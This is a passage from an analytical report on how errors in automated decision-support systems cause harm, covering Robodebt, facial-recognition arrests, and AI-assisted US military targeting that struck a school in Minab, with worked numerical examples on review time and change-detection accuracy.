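The fault lay in income averaging, which spread a year's income evenly over all 26 fortnights. Suppose a student receives benefits and earns nothing from July to December, then stops claiming and earns A$26,000 from January to June. Averaging puts A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, although the tax record and all the fortnightly reports are correct. The royal commission's expert on averaging wrote in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging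 lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the method effectively assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and many people without standard full-time jobs.

Estimates of the number of people harmed depend on what one counts:

- The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.
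- It wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).
- A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Some of these people may have owed money. The commission criticised the government for demanding payment without establishing whether they did, and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

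Unlike Horizon's bugs, the flaw could be explained in one sentence, and people did explain it. Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme carried on, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Some people could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Officials also ignored advice that questioned the scheme's legality. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019. A rule that everyone can understand is therefore easier to refute, but winning one case may not help the next person.

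### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

Facial-recognition software compares a face in a photograph with those in a database and returns the most similar ones, which may not include the person in the photograph. Police are supposed to treat a match as a lead, but some have treated it as an identification.

By September 2026 there were at least 16 known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States, according to a count by Clare Garvie of the Policing Project reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* had counted at least nine documented cases by March. Neither count can be converted to an error rate without knowing how many searches police run. The true total is probably higher, since a lawyer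 at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says police sometimes deliberately leave their use of AI out of their notes.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail after such a match. A thief in North Dakota had used a fake identity card at a bank, and police in West Fargo ran the photograph on the card through the software. It returned Lipps's social-media picture as a possible lead. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that detectives in neighbouring Fargo wrongly assumed the software had also checked surveillance images of the thief. According to her lawsuit, West Fargo police saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

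Prosecutors dropped the case against Lipps after bank records supported her account that she had been in Tennessee, though part of her detention also concerned unrelated probation violations. It is unclear whether the software was wrong. According to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), Fargo's police chief pointed out that a person whose photograph is on a fake card did not necessarily use it. If the thief had put Lipps's picture on the card, the software matched the right face, and the detectives wrongly concluded that she had used the card.

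Police often try to confirm a match by showing a witness the suspect's picture among five others. The ACLU explains that this is a weak check because the software chose the suspect for resembling the person in the image, so the witness is also likely to find that face the most familiar. The second check is not independent of the first, as was also the case with the reviewers before the Belgrade bombing.

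Courts have begun to object when police treat system output as proof. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone to have him arrested for cheque fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

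### Where the errors came from

| Case | Bad input data | Faulty software or rule | Sound output misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A stray military signal | A device that did not follow its target, and perhaps the reused track number | Yes: the crew reported a climbing plane as descending |
| Patriot | Unreliable friend-or-foe signals | Yes: it classified aircraft as missiles | Not established |
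| Horizon | Not the main fault | Yes: bugs created false shortfalls | No, the output itself was false |
| Robodebt | Not the main fault | Yes: it spread annual income evenly | No, the output itself was unsound |
| Facial recognition | Sometimes, such as a photograph from a fake card | Sometimes, when it ranks the wrong face highly | Yes: police took a lead for an identification |

None of these cases began with a stale record like the one at Minab. Updating a database would not have corrected Robodebt's arithmetic or removed Horizon's bugs. These cases count against the view that decision-support tools only pass on old errors. They don't show that stale records are rare, because they are famous for what institutions did with a system's output.

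Licence-plate readers give a rough idea of how often, in ordinary use, such errors come from the machine and how often from the people operating it. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns for civil liberties, collected cases in which these cameras had led police to the wrong people. Machine errors accounted for about a third of the mistakes. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misinterpreted the result. In San Diego, police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo, and the system found a different one that had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Police arrested all three people in it. The cases are not a random sample, but they suggest that many wrongful stops would still happen if the machines were more accurate.

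### One fault, many cases

A stale record endangers one site, but a faulty rule endangers everyone an institution applies it to. Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases, each with a separate 1 percent chance of being wrong. About ten will be wrong, and almost never more than 20. Now suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance that a software fault makes all 1,000 decisions wrong, and that otherwise none are. The average is ten in both situations, so the formula for wrong strikes gives the same result. But the second can end in catastrophe, and a long record of good results gives little warning of it.

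Repeated errors can also fall mainly on one group. Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match are Black, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Government tests have found bias in most of the algorithms, although the best ones now show very small differences between groups. Lavender's developers reportedly created a similar risk for Gaza's civil defence workers by including some of them in the training data as examples of militants.

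A repeated fault is in one way easier to deal with than scattered mistakes, because proving it once can settle many cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that in 2020 the Australian government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging. But someone has to compare cases to see the pattern, and although the Post Office could look across all its branches, subpostmasters saw only their own. In 2009 Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them, and later that year subpostmasters formed an action group.

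None of this requires computers. In 1988 the US command in the Gulf had a written directive for ships to identify all aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and the head of Central Command ordered a correction after the airliner was shot down. Software makes it easier to apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and removes the clerk who might have noticed that the results were absurd.

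### Who has to prove what

The Gulf directive also put the burden of proof on the aircraft. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the captain had every right to connect the plane with the gun battle "until proved otherwise", and added, "The proof never came." The Vincennes had broadcast warnings on distress frequencies, but Fogarty thought the busy airline pilot was probably not monitoring them and so would not have known that he had anything to disprove.

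In the other civilian cases, too, the accused had to produce the evidence. Subpostmasters had to find faults in a system they could not inspect. Welfare recipients had to account for earnings from years before. Lipps and Osorio had to show that they had been somewhere else. A wrong entry or match shifts the burden of proof only when an institution decides that it is enough to act on and that anyone who disputes it must supply evidence.

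False accusations are as old as courts, and a lying witness also leaves the accused to prove a negative. But a lawyer can ask the witness what he saw and why he is sure. A Horizon balance had no author to question, and the people who understood its faults were on the opposing side.

Four of the five systems worked without modern AI, and their failures still went beyond bad data. This supports the view that the tools add failures of their own, but that these are older than AI. However, Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in criminal justice, argues that England's presumption has become outdated now that courts see results that are only probabilities. An accounting program is supposed to give one correct balance, so a wrong one proves a fault. A facial-recognition program can return the wrong person while working as designed, so a court can't determine whether a match is right by asking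 whether the computer was "operating correctly".

### When the person harmed cannot appeal

Military targeting differs from these civilian systems in ways that should make it safer. Several people normally review a planned target, while Robodebt sent out notices that no one had reviewed. The law of war also makes the attacker responsible for verifying the target. And a command gains nothing by hitting a school, whereas the Post Office and the Australian government collected money through their mistakes.

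In practice the burden of proof can shift anyway. When staff know of no protected site near a target, the target goes forward unless someone else has evidence of a school. An old entry can stand until an analyst proves that the site has changed. The teachers and parents in Minab could have supplied that proof quickly, but they could not have known that the record existed.

Appeals were slow even where they existed, but most of the subpostmasters, welfare recipients and suspects survived to complain, compare cases and hire lawyers. Much of what the public knows about these systems comes from their persistence. People killed in a mistaken strike cannot challenge it, and their families have little recourse. Crootof points out that neither international nor domestic law provides a remedy for accidental civilian harm in war, and she proposes a way to compensate victims. Her proposal would give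 armed forces another reason to prevent such accidents, but compensation would come too late to correct the target record that led to the strike.

Any objection therefore has to come from inside the military or from an ally. In several of these cases, someone did have the right doubts. Aboard the Vincennes, a man jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged him by raising a hand. West Fargo police looked at the match with Lipps and did not act on it, but the detectives in Fargo went ahead. A safeguard in targeting would let one reasoned doubt suspend a target until someone else had resolved it. It would also delay attacks on real military sites, and would work only if the person with the doubt saw the file.

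Institutions also discover some mistakes much faster than others. The Patriot crews' victims were allies and fellow Americans, and several investigations followed. The crew of the Vincennes at first reported shooting down an F-14, and the regional command passed this on as a confirmed kill. The error came to light within hours because an airliner was overdue in Dubai. If nobody is waiting for the people in a building, or if nobody believes those who are, a similar false report may go uncorrected and the mistake will be recorded as a success for the system.

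## More targets and less time for each: what speed does to error

The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to judge one aircraft. Before the Iran war, US planners had days or weeks, but they had more than 1,000 targets to judge. In the formula for wrong strikes, a faster process can do harm by handling more sites (*N*) and by leaving reviewers less time to find bad records, which lowers the catch rate (*c*). Armed forces publish almost no figures on the second effect, though they do publish figures on the first.

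### How unusual was the first day?

Lopez (2026), in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't measure the time available to check each one, because staff prepare planned targets in advance and many people work at once. Caine said that planning against these targets had taken months, and in some cases years.

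If 100 reviewers had worked ten hours a day for five days, each of 1,000 targets would have had five hours of review. With 20 reviewers, it would have had one hour. Nobody has published the real numbers, but the normal vetting schedule suggests some strain. The intelligence agencies usually get ten working days to vet a batch of about 20 targets, and 1,000 targets would make 50 batches.

CSIS says, without giving a source, that the first day's total was a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Counts from the two wars against Iraq allow a rough test of that claim. The chief planner of the 1991 air attacks gives a figure for that war's first day in Air Force Magazine's *A Turning Point*, and Cordesman (2003) collected the daily figures for 2003 in *The Iraq War*.

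| Period | What the source counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours of the 1991 war | Separate targets | More than 150 |
| 24 hours from the evening of 21 March 2003, when the main air campaign began | "Targets, aka aim-points" | About 1,000 |
| 24 hours from the morning of 22 March 2003 (partly the same hours) | Aim-points, US aircraft only | About 500 |
| First 24 hours of the 2026 war | Targets, not defined | More than 1,000 |

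The 2026 total is almost seven times the 1991 figure but about the same as the highest figure for 2003. The comparison with 2003 depends on whether Caine counted whole sites or aim-points, the spots where weapons should land, because one large compound can contain several. As the 2003 air campaign opened, Caine's predecessor spoke of several hundred military targets, according to the Air Force Association's *Gulf War II* (2003). The first day in Iran was perhaps two to four times as large as the first day of that campaign if Caine counted whole sites, and about equal if he counted aim-points. The rise would be tenfold only if he counted whole sites and there were ten aim-points per target in 2003.

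Statements from the 2026 campaign don't make clear whether "targets" meant aim-points. According to Israel National News, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that US forces had hit nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in under 100 hours. That is about one munition per target, which suggests that he was counting something close to aim-points. But according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine had said after only 57 hours that forces had delivered tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance. The two men can't have been counting munitions in the same way.

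Opinio Juris cites reports of roughly 5,000 targets within 96 hours, but Cooper claimed less than half that for about the same period, which casts doubt on the higher figure. Central Command's own count passed 5,000 in the first ten days, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days*. Klare reports a total of more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the opening day was exceptional, as it had been in 2003.

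Even if the pace of strikes slows later in a war, crews may not have more time for each target. *Coalition Air Forces Fly 1,500 Missions March 26* (Garamone, 2003) reports that coalition aircraft made about 600 strikes on 26 March 2003, of which only about 100 were planned. Most of the rest were against Iraqi troops whom crews found as they went. Time pressure on a single decision may be greatest in those later weeks, but old database entries do the most damage on the first day, when forces work through a prepared list of fixed sites.

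The 2026 campaign used a smaller force than the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Cooper spoke of 200 fighter aircraft, whereas the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) lists about 735 for the coalition. Software may have helped commanders do as much with fewer aircraft, and better weapons probably did too, since about a third of the munitions in 2003 were unguided.

### Twenty people against two thousand

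The best-known claim about staffing comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

The figure of 2,000 looks too high for a single cell. According to the U.S. Air Force, the whole air operations centre had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003, at the start of the main air campaign. That centre ran an air war involving some 1,800 aircraft, and its work included tanker, transport and rescue missions. If the comparison is between 20 people who work on targets and the centre's entire staff, it greatly exaggerates the reduction in staff.

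The 2003 cell's workload was also modest by the standards of the Iran war. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 156 missions against the most urgent targets, such as Iraqi leaders, and 686 against other targets that moved or appeared suddenly, or about 28 missions a day. Matching that with 20 people is a real achievement, but it is weak evidence about preparing 1,000 planned targets. The units in the exercises also fired at practice targets, and the comparison measures efficiency, not how often they would have chosen the wrong building.

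Claims about speed are even vaguer. CSIS cites an estimate from Katrina Manson's book, in which an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster, but a program can label pictures ten times faster without speeding up legal review. Cooper's statement that AI turned hours or days of work into seconds has the same weakness, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) points out that he named no specific tools.

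Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike said that staff once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The time saved is small when divided among many targets. If Maven saved one officer ten hours on a list of 1,000 targets, the officer would have 36 more seconds to check each one.

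### More sites and weaker review together

An example with invented numbers separates the two effects of speed. In every row, 1 percent of the records are out of date, and the tool adds no errors of its own.

| Case | Sites | Stale records that review catches | Wrong strikes | Wrong strikes per 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list, careful review | 100 | 80% | 0.2 | 2 |
| Long list, careful review | 1,000 | 80% | 2 | 2 |
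| Short list, hurried review | 100 | 50% | 0.5 | 5 |
| Long list, hurried review | 1,000 | 50% | 5 | 5 |

The number of wrong strikes rises 25-fold between the first row and the last, although the database is no worse. The list is ten times longer, and weaker review raises the error rate 2.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. A commander who looks only at the error rate may think that little has changed.

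Better review can offset a longer list only if it catches nearly all the errors. To keep the expected number of wrong strikes at 0.2 with 1,000 sites, reviewers would have to catch 98 percent of the stale records. Even an excellent tool that raised the catch rate from 80 to 90 percent would leave an average of one wrong strike, five times as many as with the short list.

Speed is responsible for the factor of ten only if the extra 900 strikes would not otherwise have happened. If commanders would have hit the same 1,000 sites anyway, at 100 a day for ten days, *N* is the same in both campaigns and speed adds only the factor of 2.5, which raises the number of wrong strikes from two to five. Defenders of a fast opening can also argue that it may shorten a war and so reduce the total number of strikes. The Iran war does not support that argument, since O'Connor reported in November, nearly nine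 months after the war began, that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

A slower campaign also lets forces learn from their first mistake, an advantage the formula leaves out. Suppose five bad records have passed review, and forces would hit one of those sites on each of the first five days. If the first wrong strike leads them to recheck every old entry, they can spare the other four. If they hit all five on the first morning, they discover the problem too late to spare any. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab, according to the Los Angeles Times, but by the next morning forces had struck more than 1,000 targets. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine decides.

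### What reviewers can do in the time they have

The fall from 80 to 50 percent in the example is an assumption. Nobody has published what share of errors targeting staff catch at different speeds, and experiments with decision aids have produced conflicting results on whether people in a hurry rely on the aid more or less.

Checking a target often requires outside evidence, and each kind takes a minimum time to get. Suppose reading the record carefully takes two minutes and exposes 10 percent of stale entries. Comparing the record with a recent satellite image takes up to an hour and exposes half of those that remain. Asking another agency takes two days and exposes 60 percent of the rest.

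| Time for each target | Checks that fit | Stale records caught |
|---|---|---|
| Two days or more | Reading, recent image, another agency | 82% |
| One hour | Reading, recent image | 55% |
| Two minutes | Reading only | 10% |

In this model, the catch rate falls in steps. Cutting the time per target from five hours to one has no effect, because the same checks still fit, but cutting it from one hour to two minutes removes the check that would have shown a playground. It is therefore hard to judge safety from an average gain in speed without knowing which checks were dropped. Officers reportedly took 20 seconds to approve each of Lavender's targets, which puts them at the last step, with time to confirm only that the target was a man.

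The percentages are also based on the assumption that reviewers use the time they have, but the unhurried reviews of the Minab site after 2019 show that they may not.

### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of these tools argue that people can work faster without being less careful. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software gathers the data, people can spend more time on analysis and still finish sooner.

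Faster data collection need not reduce the time staff spend analyzing each site. Suppose a site once took 100 hours of work, 97 to collect data and three to analyze it. If software cuts collection to seven hours, the whole job takes ten. In the same 100 hours, staff could then handle ten times as many sites, still spend three hours analyzing each, and might catch the same share of errors as before. Or they could keep to one site and spend 93 hours analyzing it.

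A fiftyfold gain would cut into thinking time, because each site would take two hours in all, and analysis alone used to take three. Even instant data collection would make the job only about 33 times faster. So if the unnamed official's two gains really multiply to 50, either Cukor's percentages are wrong or analysts are spending less time thinking about each site.

Cukor's figures are a rough recollection, given in praise of his own project, and collecting and analysing overlap more than they suggest. An analyst who opens nine systems to assemble a file may notice while doing so that one entry dates from 2011. Dorsey and Woodcock argue similarly in Opinio Juris, defending the slow steps because that is where doubt arises. But analysts learn little from copying coordinates from one screen to another, and software that ends this task is pure gain.

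Tools can also analyze material that no person would ever see. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by a satellite company's chief technology officer that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts, so most of the images would go unreviewed without software.

No public study of targeting staff seems to have measured what reviewers do with the hours they save. The evidence about their institutions suggests that much of the gain goes into output. The Scarlet Dragon cell used the gain to operate with fewer staff. Probasco reports that Army leaders, encouraged by the exercises, then hoped units could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. Before the Iran war, Maven saved hours on the lists, but no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine in recent years without being compulsory.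 Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this was partly a choice, because the command had left those specialists out of planning as well as losing most of them to the cuts. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That may be true, but its evidence is about speed and staffing, not rigour.

### Who sets the pace

People, not software, ordered an attack on 1,000 targets in a day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, and that order shortened the time for settling the target list. IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* reports that senior Pentagon leaders repeatedly pressed the military for targets and that one source described pressure on everyone to move faster. Hegseth, whom the title quotes, promised two days into the war that there would be "no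 stupid rules of engagement". According to Straight Arrow News, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence for "expediency", a motive that can exist without any software.

The 2003 war is further evidence that commanders can set such a pace without Maven, and it shows that a very busy first day can follow long preparation. Their forces attacked about 1,000 aim-points in a day, but planning had started early the year before. According to the Air Force Association, planners reviewed every fixed target for likely civilian harm, and commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's personal approval for any strike likely to kill 30 or more civilians. They asked more than 50 times, and Rumsfeld agreed every time. The rule may still have discouraged some proposals, and preparing a request required someone to estimate the deaths. However, this account comes from an association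 that promotes air power. Reviewing likely harm near a target also does not establish that the target was correctly identified.

Maven may have reduced the notice that such a day requires. With the staff and methods of 2003, officers who received a late demand for 1,000 targets might have had to reply that they could offer only 300. A tool that assembles the list in minutes removes that limit, which was an unintended safeguard. This is plausible, but no one has shown what Central Command would have answered without Maven.

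Success with a tool can also lead leaders to ask for more. The hope of 1,000 decisions an hour came after the exercises had gone well. General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps and later led Central Command, judged the developers' progress by the efficiency of targeting, according to Probasco. That gave developers a reason to build for efficiency. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, also told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This evidence suggests that commanders set the pace, partly by choosing what the software is for, and that the software then makes a further increase look reasonable.

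### From less checking to none

Dorsey and Woodcock argue in Opinio Juris that enough speed changes the nature of the problem. The legal duty to verify a target assumes that someone has a real opportunity to assess it before the attack. At high enough speed, they write, outdated intelligence can produce many unlawful decisions before anyone could have verified them. They mention an ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

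The ambition in Probasco is less extreme because the 1,000 decisions include rejections. If a cell of 20 people made them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If 900 of them were rejections that took 20 seconds each, the remaining 100 would get nine minutes apiece, which might be enough to look at a recent picture but not to ask another agency. Whether staff can still check at that speed depends on how many sites are easy to dismiss and what they have in front of them.

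If there is no time for any check, the catch rate is zero and the formula for inherited errors becomes *N* × *s*. With 1,000 sites and 1 percent stale records, that means ten wrong strikes. If review had been catching 80 percent of the errors, reducing the time for it can multiply wrong strikes by at most five, from two to ten. Any further increase has to come from a longer list or worse records.

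A strike on a school because of an outdated entry is the same error at any speed, so in that sense speed only amplifies an old problem. Approval without checking also happens without AI. In Belgrade, one of the reviews compared a location with itself, and Robodebt notices went out with no review at all. Speed makes a difference in kind when it leaves reviewers too little time for any check, because their approval then no longer guards against error. If reviewers have some time, a command can improve their work with training, clearer warnings or a second opinion. If they have too little for any check, none of these will help, and the command has to shorten the list, correct the records beforehand or postpone the attack.

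## Whether the same tools could find outdated records

Correcting target records by hand takes longer than most crises allow. Correcting just the critical entries for North Korea took more than a year. Software that compares satellite pictures and searches public listings could check a list much faster, so some people think AI would have saved the school in Minab. Albergotti says AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than a team of analysts.

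The claim is strong for this school. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Its playground was also visible in satellite images.

But US forces already had software that could compare satellite images. Reviewers normally used it only after noticing something odd, so Albergotti's claim is about a check that runs on every record, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. How well that would work depends on how many changes the software misses and how many false alarms it raises.

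### How a check would work

An automatic check could go through these steps:

1. For each target record, the program looks up when an analyst first described the site and on what evidence.
2. It finds a satellite picture from about that date and a recent one, lines them up and marks the differences, such as a new wall, entrance or playground.
3. It searches public maps, business directories and websites for anything at the same location.
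4. It compares what it finds with the function in the record. A listing for an elementary school conflicts with "naval facility".
5. It shows the conflict to a reviewer, with the dated pictures and the listing side by side.
6. The system blocks approval until a named person has resolved the conflict and written down the reason.

In the second step, the program has to compare the recent picture with the one the original description was based on, even if that older picture is 15 years old and blurry. The planners' imagery of Minab reportedly dated from about 2019, when the building was already a school. If a program had compared that imagery with a picture from February 2026, it might have found almost no change, and an officer could have taken the result as confirmation of the false record.

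The search of public listings would probably have been an easier way to catch this error than looking at pictures, because a listing can show what a site has become and not just that it has changed. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts favour such a check, in which software would compare targets against services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person.

Listings can be incomplete or wrong. A village school may have no listing, and a map may place a school on the wrong side of a wall. An enemy who knew about the check could also list a fake school to protect a barracks. A listing is therefore a reason to review a target, but not enough to remove it automatically.

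Much of this needs no advanced AI. An ordinary program can look up coordinates on a map and stop a file from proceeding. A language model would help mainly with reading Persian websites and judging whether two differently spelled names refer to the same building.

### What change detectors find and miss

Computing power would not prevent these tools from finding outdated records. *CGEarthEye* (2025), which presents an image model trained on pictures from China's Jilin-1 satellites, reports that one consumer graphics card can compare images covering about 21,000 square kilometres an hour. If each site covered one square kilometre, the card could compare 5,000 sites in about 14 minutes.

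Accuracy is a bigger problem. The researchers tested three detectors on satellite pictures of a district of Shenzhen from early and late 2023, after training them on other parts of China. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) tested a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 172 pairs of street photographs from Los Angeles and Oakland.

| Model | Pictures | Changes found | Alarms that were right |
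|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeFormer | Satellite | 47% | 70% |
| BAN | Satellite | 56% | 82% |
| CGEarthEye | Satellite | 65% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, strictest instructions | Street | 92% | About 16% |

The best satellite detector missed about a third of the changes. Gemini missed few, but it reported a change in 77 percent of the pairs, while the reference labels marked a change in 14 percent. In the three of its false alarms that the researchers examined most closely, something physical had changed, but the labels recorded only substantial redevelopment. A targeting office would have the same difficulty, because new sheds and moved fences are common on bases and do not mean that a base has become a school.

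The Shenzhen detectors were also trained mainly on images of buildings being built or demolished. In Minab the building remained, and the important changes were a wall, some entrances and markings on the ground. A detector that recognises only those two kinds of change could miss all of these, even if it worked perfectly.

Small changes are hard to detect, even with tools meant to find them. *Multi-Modal Building Change Detection for Large-Scale Small Changes* (2026) found that many methods missed small building changes or raised false alarms, and that poor light made colour pictures less useful. *UrbanCDNet* (2026), on building monitoring in South Korea, explains that a few extra pixels around a small object can double its apparent size and turn a useful detection into a noisy alert. Each pixel in the Shenzhen pictures covers 75 centimetres, so a boundary wall may be thinner than one pixel.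 Military satellites probably take sharper pictures, so these results may understate what an intelligence agency could do.

A detector that works in one place can fail in another. Bou, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Sensing Change Detection via Weak Temporal Supervision*, scored detectors with a measure called F1, which combines the share of changes found (*R*) with the share of alarms that are right (*P*):

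**F1 = 2PR / (P + R)**

Bou and colleagues tested ways to train detectors without expensive labels. One of their detectors, trained on French aerial photographs, scored 77 percent out of a possible 100 on one unfamiliar collection of images and 14 percent on another. A rival model did best on the French photographs, with 78 percent, but scored only 4 percent on the second unfamiliar collection. Training on local examples might raise the scores. For Iran, an agency would need pictures of Iranian sites whose history it already knows.

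Once a program has found a change, it still has to identify what the building is for. *CGEarthEye* calls a common test of this skill, the Functional Map of the World, challenging. The test's categories include educational institutions and military facilities. Adapting only the last part of the paper's smallest model to the task gave accuracy more than 35 percent lower than retraining the whole model. For the largest model, the loss was only a little over 2 percent. These results suggest that a small, lightly adapted model is a poor choice for this job, but they do not show how often a good model would mistake a school for a barracks.

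*Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) proposes leaving doubtful cases to people. The program would decide as many cases as it can while missing at most 5 percent of the changed area in a trial set of images, and people would decide the rest. The researchers have not yet tested this rule. They also plan to count missed buildings separately, because a program could find 95 percent of the changed area and still overlook a small building entirely. The count of missed buildings matters more for a target list.

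### What false alarms do to a long list

Suppose a command has 5,000 sites on its list and 100 of the records are outdated. The table shows what happens if a reviewer needs an hour for each alarm. The first three rows use the share of changes that the best Shenzhen detector found, with invented false-alarm rates. The last row uses Gemini's results on the street photographs.

| Stale records the tool flags | Sound records it flags | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Hours of review |
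|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | 65 | 49 | 57% | 114 |
| 65% | 5% | 65 | 245 | 21% | 310 |
| 65% | 20% | 65 | 980 | 6% | 1,045 |
| 92% | 74% | 92 | 3,626 | 2% | 3,718 |

With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, about four out of five alarms would be wrong, because sound records outnumber outdated ones by 49 to one. In Shenzhen, 86 percent of alarms were right, but that figure would not carry over to such a list. The district there had hundreds of building changes within months. In a place where little changes, the same detector would have fewer real changes to find, so a smaller share of its alarms would be right.

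Even so, the detector in the second row would be useful. Twenty reviewers working ten hours a day could check its 310 alarms in a day and a half, whereas checking all 5,000 records would take them 25 days. The detector in the last row would save them little time, since checking its alarms would take almost 19 days. The first three detectors also leave 35 stale records unflagged. A search of public listings could find some of these. If it independently caught 70 percent of stale records, the two checks together would miss 0.35 × 0.30, or about 10 percent.

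The alarms become less reliable as the list improves. Once reviewers have corrected all but 25 of the stale records, the detector in the second row will raise about 16 correct alarms and 249 false ones, so only 6 percent will be correct. Managers may then conclude that the tool has stopped working and switch it off, just as new records begin to go out of date.

All of this favours running the check throughout the year. A few hundred alarms are manageable in peacetime but hard to clear in the last days before a war, when getting a new image or an answer from another agency may take too long. Clearing them also requires specialists. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

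### What Palantir added to Maven

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that do part of such a check. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions review the underlying intelligence again, look for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. According to Torpey, they have reportedly caught some anomalies already.

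That claim comes from one unnamed person and omits the figures needed to judge whether the functions work: how many records the software examined, how many of its alarms were false and how many stale records it missed. "Some anomalies" could mean five of six stale records or five of 500, and could include spelling mistakes. No independent test with these figures seems to be public. It is also unclear whether the software compares images and searches public listings or only looks for contradictions within military files. If it only checks military files, it could miss a school that none of them mentions.

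Palantir has commercial reasons to talk about these functions. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) presents the company's focus on civilian protection as preparation for the challenge of a divided Washington. The pitch may still do some good, though it is not evidence that the product works. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries need to start asking for such features. If protecting civilians helps sell software, companies have a reason to build these features before militaries ask for them.

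The new functions also make it less clear who is responsible for errors in the data. Palantir says finding deficiencies in the intelligence is not its job, and two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. But the company now supplies software that looks for such deficiencies. Officers could reasonably expect it to find them, so the Pentagon needs to tell them what the software checks and who is responsible for a record it misses.

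### What a cancer trial measured

The best evidence that a tool can help people catch more without raising more false alarms comes from medicine. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026). The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as usual. In the other, a program rated the risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the highest-risk X-rays.

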